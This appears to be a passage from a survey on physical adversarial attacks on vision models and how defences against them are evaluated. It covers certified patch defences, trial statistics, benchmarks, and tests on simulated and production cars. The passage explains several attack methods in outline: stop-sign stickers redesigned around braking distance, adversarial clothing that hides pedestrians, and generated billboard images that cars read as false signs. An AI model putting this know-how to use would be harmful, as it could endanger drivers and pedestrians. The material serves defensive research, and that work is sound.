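One advantage of certificates in the physical world is that the proof holds for any colours in the patch, so it covers whatever a printer, a camera or bad light might do to the pattern. A defender therefore does not have to film the patch under every condition, but still needs to check clean images from many distances and angles, because the same sign may be certified in one frame and not in the next.

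The size limit is harder to meet. A certificate applies only to patches up to a set size in the image, and a patch's size in the image changes with distance. A board that fills 2% of the frame at 10 metres fills about 8% at 5 metres. Xiang and colleagues could certify 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch of that size, and 20.5% against one covering a quarter of the image. If the defender sets the limit too low, the guarantee does not apply. Setting it too high barely affects clean accuracy but reduces the share of images they can certify.

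For adversarial clothes, a higher limit would not help much. A mask that hides a shirt and trousers hides nearly all of the person, leaving the detector only the head, hands and shoes to recognise. ObjectSeeker has the same problem, because any line that puts the whole outfit on one side leaves little more than a head or a pair of shoes on the other. These proofs depend on enough of the object being visible outside the attacker's area.

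The proof takes much more computation when there are several patches. To handle two patches, PatchCleanser has to use pairs of masks instead of single ones, and the certificate has to cover every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, the number of combinations rises from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two. Zheng and colleagues report that the computation ObjectSeeker needs also grows exponentially with the number of patches.

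Only 20 of the 65 physical attacks listed by Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the form of a patch. Another 12 are clothing, 8 use light, 2 exploit the camera and 2 use sound. A certificate depends only on which pixels change, so it would cover a small spot of light as well as a sticker, but not a projector that lights up the whole sign or a film over the lens that alters the entire picture.

### What a narrow guarantee is worth

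Xiang and colleagues call certified robustness "a pathway toward ending the arms race". For small patches on certified images, the race is over, because no new attack can invalidate a correct proof.

Certificates are also easier to keep up to date, because nobody has to design an adaptive attack to test them. After retraining a classifier, an operator can run the 666 maskings again on each test image and count the images that pass.

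But the attacker can run the same check and, if he can choose which sign to attack, look for one that fails. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, 40% of the signs failed even after retraining. Some of those may be impossible to attack, but he loses little by trying.

An attacker who needs to target a particular certified sign has to use a larger pattern, several patches or a different kind of attack. This makes attacking a sign harder, because a larger pattern attracts more attention. Certification does little to stop someone who wants to walk past a camera undetected, because clothes can cover most of the body without seeming odd.

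## Why are defences harder to evaluate in the physical world than on stored images?

A team working with stored images can attack thousands of photographs overnight and repeat the whole test after every change to the defence. Tests with real objects take much longer because someone has to print each pattern, wear or mount it, and film it under many conditions. The results are also harder to interpret. If a printed attack fails, the defence may have worked, but the pattern may also have been badly designed or printed.

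### What may the attacker build?

A defender has to say what the attacker is allowed to do. Otherwise, as Carlini and colleagues point out, either no experiment could prove the defender wrong or a trivial one would. For stored images, they give a definition of robustness that includes such a limit:

E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], with D(x, x′) < ε.

This is the average worst-case loss that adversarial training is designed to reduce. D measures how much the altered image x′ differs from the original x, and ε is the largest difference the attacker is allowed. Researchers usually can't calculate the worst case exactly, but two teams that use the same D and ε are at least testing the same claim.

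Physical attacks have no agreed distance measure (D) or limit on the size of the perturbation (ε). Zhang and colleagues took their standard patch size from an earlier attack paper, but a real attacker could use a larger patch.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed vehicle stickers to fool models that analyse pictures taken from almost straight above. They derived the design limits from the physical object. A sticker had to fit on one flat panel, use colours their printer could produce, and have detail coarse enough for the camera to record. For example, a sticker 2 metres wide with 256 points across has points about 0.8 cm wide. If each pixel of the photograph covers 5.6 cm, its width spans about seven points, which blur together.

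These limits are based on measurements, but they apply only to that printer, camera height and vehicle size. For clothing, the only obvious physical limit is the wearer's body, and any stricter limit depends on a judgement about what looks suspicious.

### Too many viewing conditions

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, attached printed patches to seven objects, including traffic signs, a laptop and a book, and photographed them from many positions. From less than a metre away, the patches fooled an image classifier in 63% of photographs taken from nearly straight in front, but in only 0.2% of those taken from 45 degrees or more to the side. Between 1 and 3 metres, they worked in 67% of the photographs from the side. Differences between the objects may explain some of this change, but a tester cannot assume that the effect of angle at one distance holds at another.

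The number of combinations to test grows quickly, even when each condition is varied only coarsely. Three distances, five light levels and six ranges of angle make 90 combinations, before the tester varies the weather, the background or the person.

### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

On stored images, an adaptive attacker can usually calculate a gradient through both the detector and the defence. A physical pattern also passes through a printer, the scene and a camera, which provide no gradient, so the attacker has to simulate or approximate them. A poor simulation weakens the attack and makes the defence look better than it is.

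The optimisation can also fail without anyone noticing. Shrestha and colleagues ran the same attack on two segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. Against one of them, UPerNet-Swin-T, the attack succeeded only 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.3% for an unoptimised sticker of the same size. But the attack's loss, which should have fallen, had risen by 8% over 3,000 steps. After the team changed the attack's objective and the way it handled colours, the success rate rose to 5.9%. The team was working in simulation, where it could easily try again. A team that had printed the first sticker might have filmed it for days and concluded that the model was robust.

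Carlini and colleagues recommend trying several different attacks, each tuned to the defence, but in the physical world each attempt requires a new object. Even in the clothes study, only two of the nine defences were tested on clothes designed specifically to beat them. A team can run old footage through a new defence with little effort, but nobody designed the clothes in that footage to beat that defence.

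Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that a major reason physical tests are usually limited and qualitative is the work of making and testing patches. They propose showing the patch on a screen and replacing people with life-sized cardboard cut-outs, so that the tester can change the pattern without printing it and repeat exactly the same pose. However, a screen is flat and emits its own light, so the method cannot show how ink or creased cloth would change the pattern.

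### How many failed attacks are enough?

Suppose an attack has a true success rate of p. The chance that it fails in all of n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all three trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 63%, because an attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three in about 5% of such tests.

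| Independent trials, all without a success | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Showing with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time takes 59 trials without a success. Doing this separately for 90 viewing conditions takes 5,310 trials. If the true rate were exactly 5% in every condition, the tester should still expect to see no successes in about four of them by chance. Being 95% sure about all 90 at once would take 147 trials in each, or 13,230 in total.

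He could instead spread 59 trials randomly over the 90 conditions. If none succeeded, the average success rate would probably be below 5%, but the defence could still have a weak spot. Suppose the attack always works in one condition and never in the others. The 59 trials would miss that condition 52% of the time, while an attacker who knew about it could seek it out. Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion times, for which a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

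Physical tests are much better at showing that a defence fails than that it works. If an attack succeeds in 15 of 20 independent trials, the defence is clearly inadequate under those conditions, however it performs under others.

### Why many frames may be only a few trials

A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 60 frames in two seconds, but these are not independent trials, because the wearer, the creases in the shirt, the light and the background hardly change in that time. If a fold hides the most important part of the pattern, the attack may fail in every frame.

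Statisticians estimate how much such a sample is worth with the formula

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the total number of frames, m is the number in each clip, and r is the correlation between results in the same clip. If r is 0, every frame counts as a separate trial. If r is 1, each clip counts once. In the clothes study, each result probably rests on 64 frames of each of two wearers. With a correlation of 0.1, those 128 frames would be worth about 18 independent trials, and with 0.5 only about four. Nobody has published the real correlation. Taking frames from a full turn, as Zhang and colleagues did, covers more angles than two seconds of someone standing still, but it does not add more people.

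Shrestha and colleagues tested their sticker attack on two die-cast model vehicles, photographing each pose with and without a printed sticker. The attack never worked in the 21 pairs within the range of altitudes they had simulated. If the pairs were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 13.3%. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, which is below that bound, so the test could not show whether the sticker worked as well as in simulation or not at all.

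The 21 pairs came from seven poses. Counting each pose as one trial raises the upper bound to 35%. One pose also accounted for most of the average drop in the detector's confidence, which was 0.024 with that pose and 0.003 without it. The attack did succeed once, in a photograph taken from closer than the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues report that success but leave it out of the calculation, and claim only that they detected no transfer from simulation to the real stickers.

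What counts as a new trial depends on the claim being tested. Filming one person on 59 different days would provide a lot of evidence about how the defence handles changes in light and in how the clothes hang, but little about whether it would protect other people.

### Equipment and controls

Different equipment can change the result too. Bagley and colleagues note that the choice of camera can significantly affect an attack. Printers may also matter. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which colours their printer could produce, then limited the attack to those. In simulation, this limit made the attack clearly more effective against three of six segmentation models.

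Attack success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6% across three random sets of colours that were equal in number, lightness and saturation but different in hue. A defence might therefore look good simply because the tester's printer had inks unsuited to the attack.

A test also has to separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. Against the detector FCOS, an optimised sticker succeeded 5.3% of the time in simulation, and an unoptimised one of the same size succeeded 4.9% of the time, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from having a sticker there at all. Without the unoptimised sticker for comparison, a tester might credit a defence with stopping an adversarial effect that barely existed, or blame it for failing to restore the covered parts of the object.

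### 94,000 images and 540 photographs

Zheng and colleagues published a benchmark in 2025 to make tests of patch defences comparable. Earlier papers had used different attacks, settings and patch positions, and some had measured only how well a defence found the patch. The benchmark covers 11 defences (nine empirical and two certified), 13 attacks and 11 detectors.

Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches, 88 by running eight of the attacks against all 11 detectors and six with the other five attacks. They pasted each patch into photographs to make 1,000 images per patch, or 94,000 in total. They also changed some of the defences to make the comparison fair. Most of the patches were too smooth for LGS to remove by its usual darkening, so the team used LGS only to locate the patch and then filled in the area as they did for other defences. They also rebuilt much of DIFFender from its description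 because the published code was incomplete. The benchmark's results for these two defences may therefore not hold for the original versions.

A defence that finds a patch accurately may still fail to protect the person wearing it. Zheng and colleagues measure how well a defence finds a patch by dividing the area shared by the patch and the defence's mask by the total area the two cover. A mask that covers only a quarter of the patch and nothing else scores 25%, but this may be enough to break the pattern. A mask that covers the whole patch and also the wearer's head might score 70%, but the detector may still miss the person.

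The table compares three defences against three patches. Each cell lists the overlap, then the average precision (AP) for people.

| Patch | AP with no defence | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, made to transfer between detectors | 37% | 77%, AP 79% | 18%, AP 68% | 24%, AP 74% |
| Repeating texture from Hu and colleagues | 44% | 49%, AP 68% | 44%, AP 80% | 21%, AP 73% |
| Naturalistic dog picture | 73% | 11%, AP 81% | 39%, AP 81% | 25%, AP 83% |

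NAPGuard had the highest overlap but the lowest AP of the three defences against the repeating texture. It found far less of the dog-picture patch than NutNet did, yet the two had the same AP. Defences found larger patches more easily but protected people less well against them. A high score for finding patches is therefore poor evidence that a defence will keep people visible to the detector.

The benchmark also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target, some more direct than others. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the papers that introduced those defences. For NAPGuard, they included the defence's output in the attack's objective, and for LGS they made the patch smoother. PAD had no usable gradient, so they attacked it indirectly by making the patch resemble its surroundings.

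SAC was easy to bypass, but PAD was largely unaffected. DIFFender held up better than NutNet, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the randomness in its diffusion model. They conclude that adaptive attacks can largely bypass existing defences, but complex or random defences, and those that target a property shared by all patches, are relatively robust.

The evidence that complexity and randomness make a defence robust is weak, since both also seemed to protect the defences with obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues broke. PAD's result may mean that it is robust, or that nobody has yet found a good approximation to its gradient.

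For the physical test, Zheng and colleagues chose 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro, or 18 per patch, at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, five levels of light and angles from −90 to 90 degrees. If the angles are split into six ranges, there are 90 combinations of distance, light and angle, so no patch can have appeared in more than a fifth of them. Each combination has six frames on average, counting all the patches. Even if a defence stopped the attack in all six and the frames were independent, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the attack's success rate for that combination would be 39%.

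The sample is large enough to show broad trends. The attacks weakened with distance. The defences did better in brighter light and worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences that do well on stored images generally do well on printed patches too.

PAD was an exception, because it often erased people along with the patches. On stored images, it had the second-highest mean AP of the nine empirical defences (76.1%, compared with 76.5% for NutNet), but many of the others did better than it in the physical test. Its tendency to erase people was barely apparent on clean stored images, where it lowered AP only from 92.7% to 91.4%.

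### Two verdicts on Jedi

Tarchoun and colleagues presented Jedi, an entropy-based defence, as resilient to realistic patches. Zheng and colleagues agree that it withstands adaptive attacks relatively well, because lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the attack. But Zhang and colleagues made a set of printed clothes to fool three other detectors, and it hid its wearers from a detector with Jedi in 87.50% of frames.

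Size probably explains much of the difference. Lowering the entropy of a small patch leaves an attacker little room for an effective pattern, while a shirt and trousers provide far more area. A defence that paints over a whole outfit also removes most of the person. There is a hint of this in the benchmark, where AP with Jedi was 63% against the square T-SEA patch but only 35% against a rectangular pattern called AdvCloak. However, AP was also lower against AdvCloak with every other defence, so AdvCloak may simply be a stronger attack.

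The design of the attack may also matter. Zheng and colleagues took their adaptive attack from Jedi's own paper, and the people who design a defence may not find the best way to beat it. But the clothes were not designed against Jedi, and clothes optimised with Jedi included might do even better than 87.50%.

Rendering explains less. It may account for Jedi's fall from first place in rendered images to fifth on film, but Jedi's AP was already only 17% in the rendered images, which involved no printing. Its mean AP in the benchmark was 68% with the same type of detector, Faster R-CNN.

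Separating these explanations would require printed attacks designed directly against Jedi at several sizes, from a small patch to a full outfit. Zhang and colleagues varied patch size only for feature norm clipping and only on stored images. Zheng and colleagues leave printed clothes to future work.

### Substitutes for physical trials

Because physical trials are so expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper tests that keep some of the realism.

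APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of 60 printed patches in real places. Any team can run a new defence on it and compare the results with earlier ones. The printing, light and camera are real, but nobody can change the patches or the views afterwards, so the collection cannot be used to test a new defence against an attack designed to beat it. The patches may also be weak against the detector in use, as they were in Liu and colleagues' test of SAC, which leaves few errors for the defence to correct.

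APRICOT also seems too narrow to train a defence on. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on it, average precision against the pattern from Xu and colleagues' T-shirt fell from 50% to 41%.

In a driving simulator such as CARLA, the tester chooses the camera position, weather, light and traffic, and can repeat a dangerous situation as often as necessary. Yuan and Zhang note that the simulated scenes may not match any real place. The tester also has to trust that the simulator models printing, surfaces and cameras accurately, and Jedi's results show that a ranking can change when the test uses real clothes.

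**Realistic compositing.** REAP pastes patches onto traffic signs in real street photographs and adjusts each patch to the sign's angle and lighting. The tester can redesign the patch for every defence. But each photograph shows the sign from only one position, and the patch is never printed or photographed.

AdvScene uses photographs of a real scene, taken from many sides, to build a 3D copy out of small, translucent blobs of colour, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting. It then adds a patch designed for one view by recolouring the blobs on an object's surface and adding new ones for fine detail. It keeps the blobs close to the surface so that the patch does not appear to float. The tester can then place a virtual camera anywhere. Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views per scene.

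They checked the method against photographs of seven objects, rendering each scene from the same positions as the real camera. They also tested a simpler method, which pastes a flat patch onto each picture and adjusts the patch's shape. The table gives attack success rates for some of the conditions.

| Distance and angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Flat patch pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
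| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| 3 m or more, 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement with the real photographs, meaning that the two overall success rates differ by 0.70 percentage points. This overstates the agreement because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Across the eight combinations of distance and angle, the average error is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the pasted patch. Even matching rates would not show that the attack worked in the same pictures.

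AdvScene is clearly better than pasting in a flat patch, especially close up and from the side, but beyond 3 metres it makes the attack look much stronger than it is. Yuan and Zhang therefore rely mainly on shorter distances, although a car has to recognise a stop sign from much further away. Their physical check used a classifier and rigid objects, so it provides little evidence about person detectors or clothes. They also left out changing light, weather, motion blur and printing faults, and tested no defences.

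| Substitute | What the tester can control | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed patches (APRICOT) | Only the choice of photographs | New attacks and new views |
| Simulator (CARLA) | Pattern, camera position, weather, light, traffic | A particular real place; real printing and cameras |
| Realistic compositing (REAP) | Pattern | Printing; other views of the same sign |
| Reconstructed scene (AdvScene) | Pattern, distance, camera position | Changing light and weather; printing faults; moving people |
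| Screen and cut-outs | Pattern, size, angle, pose | Ink, cloth, natural movement |

These methods are most useful for deciding what to test physically. A team can include the defence when optimising the attack pattern, search thousands of simulated views for those where the attack works best, and then print the pattern and film it from those views. A successful physical attack shows that the defence can be broken in reality. If the attack fails, the team has at least tested the defence where it was most likely to break.

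### What a physical test should report

At a minimum, readers need the following to judge a claim that a defence works in the physical world:

1. **The limits on the attacker.** The largest area he may cover, as a share of the object, and any limits on shape, material and appearance.
2. **An attack made for this defence.** At least one printed object designed with the defence included, and evidence that the optimisation worked before anyone printed it.
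3. **Controls.** Results for the same object with no pattern and with an unoptimised pattern of the same size, each with and without the defence. Without the defence, the printed attack should succeed often enough to give the defence something to stop.
4. **Results for each condition.** Success rates by distance, angle and light, including the worst, as well as the average.
5. **The number of independent trials.** How many people, objects, prints and filming sessions the frames come from, with an upper bound calculated from those instead of from the frames.
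6. **The equipment and scoring.** The printer, material, camera and image size, and the confidence at which a detection counts.

The clothes study meets some of these requirements, such as giving the scoring rule and reporting results by angle and distance. But it had only two wearers, and the filmed results include no plain outfit for comparison. The finding that the clothes defeat most of the defences is strong enough to hold despite these limitations, but showing that a defence had stopped them would require many more wearers.

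## Does fooling a model mean fooling the vehicle?

A car has several chances to recover from a detector's mistake. As it approaches a stop sign, its camera may take 20 pictures a second, and the detector searches each one for the sign. A tracker links these results from frame to frame, a planner decides where the car should stop, and a controller works the brakes. An attack on the detector succeeds at the system level only if the error gets through all these stages and changes what the car does.

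The tracker filters out many of the detector's errors. It starts a record of an object once the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and deletes the record once the detector has missed it in R frames in a row. Baidu's driving software, Apollo, uses an H of 4 and an R of 6. At 20 frames a second, the detector has to miss a sign for 0.3 seconds before Apollo deletes its record, and a false sign that appears in only one or two frames never gets a record. Some trackers keep records much longer, including one research tracker with an R of 40, or two seconds at the same frame rate.

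The brakes set a deadline. A car travelling at speed v that slows down at a rate a needs a distance of

v² / 2a

to stop. At 30 mph (13.4 metres a second), with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is 15 metres. A hiding attack has to keep the sign off the record until the car is that close. If the attack only starts working at 10 metres, it is too late, because the car is already braking. With gentle braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, the distance is 26 metres. This makes hiding the sign easier, since detectors find distant signs harder to detect anyway.

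### A production car on a test track

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked a production car's sign-recognition system without knowing how it worked. They altered speed-limit signs so that their own classifiers misread them, and at first expected fewer than 5% to fool the car. To avoid printing hundreds of useless signs, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away and ran the photos through a different classifier. They kept the 100 or so designs that fooled this classifier from more than 90% of the viewpoints at which it could read the ordinary sign.

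The team picked some of these by hand, printed them at full size and put them up among ordinary signs around a track in the Negev desert. They drove the car past at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what its recognition system reported. Around 40% of the altered signs fooled it, and those did so on almost every lap. This is a high rate for an attack on an unknown system, but it applies only to designs that had passed two rounds of selection.

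The 40% figure also depends on how Morgulis and colleagues scored the test. Some signs made the recognition system freeze for about a minute, which they counted as a success. They counted no reaction as a failure, because ignoring an adversarial sign is a reasonable way to deal with it. In a hiding attack, the attacker wants no reaction, so the 40% is not comparable with success rates for hiding attacks. The test also measured only the recognition system's output, not whether a wrong reading changed the car's speed.

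### High miss rates, no violations

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested how detection errors affect a car's braking, but only in a simulator. They used three published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors: RP2 (the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They printed the altered signs and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres away down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they calculated how often a detector found the sign. A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph while the simulator randomly deleted detections to match the rates measured on the road.

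Across the five pairs of attack and detector tested, the attacks made the detectors miss the sign about 45% of the time on average, and the most successful reached 71.2%. But no attack made the simulated car cross the stop line, because the tracker always had a record of the sign before the car reached its braking distance.

The 71.2% also makes the attack look much stronger than it was. It is RP2's average result against YOLOv2 over the nine distance ranges, and at most of those distances YOLOv2 could not detect an ordinary stop sign either. The table is based on detection rates measured by Wang and colleagues.

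| Distance | Ordinary sign missed | Altered sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 m | 0% | 41.8% |
| 5 to 10 m | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 to 15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% |
| 15 to 20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% |
| 20 to 25 m | 100% | 99.9% |
| 25 to 45 m (four ranges) | 100% | 100% |
| Average of the nine ranges | 66.4% | 71.2% |

The stickers raised the average miss rate by less than 5 points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 missed the altered sign slightly less often than the ordinary one. The stickers had a clear effect only within 10 metres, and at 25 mph the car needs about 10 metres to stop even with hard braking.

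YOLOv3 found the ordinary sign in every frame at 15 to 20 metres, so an attack could have made a difference at that distance. But the detector still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames, which was more than enough for the tracker.

### An attack designed around the brakes

Wang and colleagues then redesigned RP2 and FTE to work at the distances that matter for stopping. Earlier attackers had optimised their patterns for a range of sign sizes in the image and treated every size as equally likely. A car driving at constant speed actually takes far more pictures of a small, distant sign than of a large, near one. If s is the width of the sign in the image, the number of frames at each width is proportional to

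1 / s².

A sign 50 pixels wide gets four times the weight of one 100 pixels wide. The team also left out any size that a sign would reach in the camera image only once the vehicle was within braking distance of it.

These changes raised the share of missed detections by 17 to 21 points, but the effect on the car was much larger. The table gives the share of runs in which the car crossed the stop line, with ten runs per cell. With the original attacks, the car never crossed it.

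| Detector and redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 100% | Not reported | Not reported |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 40% | 100% | Not reported |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The team reported only combinations in which the car always stopped at an ordinary sign. The 10% also required an extra penalty on sharp colour changes in the pattern. Higher speeds helped the attacker because a faster car has to start braking further from the sign.

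Even the original attacks could work if the car was set up differently. With gentle braking and Apollo's tracking rule, the original FTE attack made a car with YOLOv5 cross the line in 20% of runs at 35 mph. With the tracking rule from Autoware, another driving package, it did so in 50%. Averaged over six combinations of tracking rule and braking, the original attack succeeded in 18% of runs and the redesigned one in 98%.

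The simulator may also have made hiding an object harder than it is on a real road. It deleted detections at random, so the misses were scattered, but on a real road they tend to come in runs. Apollo deletes its record of an object after six misses in a row but keeps it if the six are scattered. The same average miss rate could therefore cause more violations on the road than in the simulator.

For pedestrians, an existing attack succeeded at the system level without any redesign. When Wang and colleagues simulated Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt, the car hit the wearer in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned shirt raised this to 82%. However, the team pasted the patterns into video digitally and reported no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. With the original pattern, YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 96% of frames at 20 to 25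 metres but in none at 5 to 10 metres, so some of the distant misses may have had little to do with the shirt.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the stop-sign result as a reason to test attacks on real hardware, where the car's movements determine what its camera records next. It also describes an attack by Sato and colleagues on automated lane centring, in which patches on the road surface made the car leave its lane before a driver could react. Attacks can therefore succeed at the system level, but a high miss rate is poor evidence that they will.

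### Four production cars

Largely the same team, based at the University of California, Irvine, then tested the sign attacks on production cars and presented the results at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four vehicle models whose recognition systems represent at least 33.2% of those sold in the United States in 2023. They altered stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs using versions of RP2, SIB and FTE designed on YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. The researchers did not know how the cars' own models worked.

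Researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, driving past the altered sign three times for each at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 in none, for a success rate of 6.67% (6 of 90 runs). The average in the papers that introduced the attacks was 51.6%.

The percentages in the original papers count the frames in which a model misses the sign, while those from the test on production cars count whole drives past it. A car that detects the sign in only a few frames may still display it, so an attack can succeed in most frames and still fail on the drive as a whole. The low rate may therefore reflect patterns that were less effective against unfamiliar models, occasional detections that were enough for the car to recognise the sign, or both. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out attacks that work some of the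 time.

The copies of the attacks may also have been weaker than the originals. None of the code was public when Wang and colleagues prepared their 2023 study, and the researchers they contacted could not provide it. They rebuilt RP2 and FTE themselves, and for SIB they printed images that its designers had shared. Their copy of RP2 seems faithful, since it succeeded in 61.0% of frames under conditions where the original paper reports about 63.5%. SIB made Faster R-CNN miss the sign only 5.2% of the time, perhaps because the team's version of the detector differed from the original. An original attack might therefore still work on a production car that resists a copy of it.

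### Signs that stay in memory

The Irvine team found that commercial systems commonly use what they call spatial memorisation. Once the system has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car reaches a point where the sign no longer applies, for example when the car drives past it. An ordinary tracker deletes a sign after a certain number of missed frames, but these systems keep it regardless of how many frames they miss it in.

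This makes hiding attacks harder, because the attacker has to prevent every detection that would put the real sign in memory. Appearing attacks become easier, since the system will keep a false sign in memory after only one such detection.

The team therefore devised new measures that account for memory by scoring an attack on what the whole system retains as the car drives past, instead of on the average over frames. By these measures, success rates for hiding and appearing attacks can differ by 93.8 percentage points or more. The usual frame-based measures can be wrong by about 50 points.

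A simplified version shows where such differences come from. Divide the approach into n separate moments and assume that what happens at one does not affect the others. If a hiding attack succeeds at moment i with probability pᵢ, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

If an appearing attack succeeds at moment i with probability qᵢ, its chance of getting the false sign into memory is

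1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ).

The table shows the results for ten moments with the same success rate at each.

| Success rate at each moment | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 35% | Almost 100% |
| 0.99 | 90% | Almost 100% |

A hiding attack that works nine times out of ten at any given moment can fail on most drives, because it has to work at every moment. An appearing attack only has to work once, so it can succeed on most drives even if it works one time in ten. With five independent moments and a success rate of 0.5 at each, hiding succeeds on 3% of drives and appearing on 97%. A frame average would give 50% for both, overstating hiding and understating appearing by about 47 percentage points.

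In a real drive, the outcomes at different moments are correlated. If the same light and angle decide the outcome for the whole approach, a hiding attack with a success rate of 0.9 works on 90% of drives, and an appearing attack with a rate of 0.1 works on 10%. The true figures will usually lie between these and the ones in the table. The rates also change with distance, and a hiding attack can do no better over the whole approach than its lowest rate along the way.

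A slower car also gives the camera more chances to detect the sign. Between 30 and 20 metres, the redesigned FTE attack made YOLOv5 miss the sign in 99.7% of frames at first and 93.4% closer in. At 35 mph, this was enough to cause a violation in every simulated run with an ordinary tracker. If instead a single detection stored the sign in memory permanently, frames were independent and the camera took 20 frames a second, the attack would hide the sign over those 10 metres about 63% of the time. At 5 mph, the camera would take seven times as many frames over the same distance, and the figure would fall to 4%. The slow drives in the commercial test may therefore have made hiding attacks harder than they would be in normal traffic.

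### Does memory explain the failures?

Spatial memorisation does not seem to be the main reason the attacks failed. In the Irvine team's test, the only model without it resisted every attack, while two of the attacks succeeded every time against a model that had it.

Memory therefore cannot explain all the results. The car without memory most likely resisted the attacks because patterns designed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN did not fool its own model. In the car that was fooled, the attack evidently prevented any detection that would have stored the sign, so memory gave no protection.

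Memory may still have stopped some attacks on the other cars. It would also help explain why every combination gave the same result three times, since a hiding attack has to be nearly perfect at each moment to have much chance of working. But identical conditions on each drive could produce the same pattern. The signs that fooled the car in 2019 also did so on almost every lap. To measure memory's effect, someone would have to test the same car with the memory on and off, which probably requires the manufacturer's help.

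The average result across the four car models indicates that a published attack is less likely to work on an unknown car than the papers suggest, but it is a poor guide to the risk for any particular model. Patterns designed on publicly available detectors, using published methods, hid a sign from one of the cars on every drive. An attacker with access to that car model could test patterns in advance and ignore the cars that resist them.

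### False signs on newer tests

Spatial memorisation should make appearing attacks more promising. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that was tried on production cars from two leading brands. The method, DiffSign, uses an AI image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that a detector detects as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching any real sign.

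The team drove each car past the pictures ten times per scenario, with the picture either straight ahead or to the side. They counted a run as a success when the dashboard or central screen showed the false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing warning, and 97% of runs succeeded. Between runs they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory, so a false sign from one run could not count in the next.

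People were harder to fool, but in a survey of 121 people, 21% thought a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, and 41% thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

The gap between the 97% and the Irvine team's 6.67% is in the direction expected if memory matters, but the attacks also differed, so memory may not be the cause. In digital tests on eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB, an older appearing attack. DiffSign might therefore have worked well on the cars even without memory.

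Ma and colleagues did not measure whether the real cars braked. In a simulator, DiffSign made the car stop for a false stop sign in all ten runs, while three older appearing attacks never did. The older attacks worked only at close range, which left the car too little time to respond. In outdoor tests, YOLOv3 detected the DiffSign picture from up to 30 metres away, but the SIB picture only from about 15. A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but the car will brake only if the detection also comes early enough.

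Some defences that might stop these pictures would make the car worse at reading real signs. The team tested three patch defences on a sign-recognition model:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| NAPGuard | 83% | The model still found 97% of ordinary signs |
| SAC | 58% | |
| NutNet | 44% | The model found only 4% of ordinary signs |

NutNet was the best empirical defence in Zheng and colleagues' person-detection benchmark, but no manufacturer could use it in this form for sign detection, because it would also remove nearly every real sign. Ma and colleagues suggest that it may mistake ordinary parts of the image for patches.

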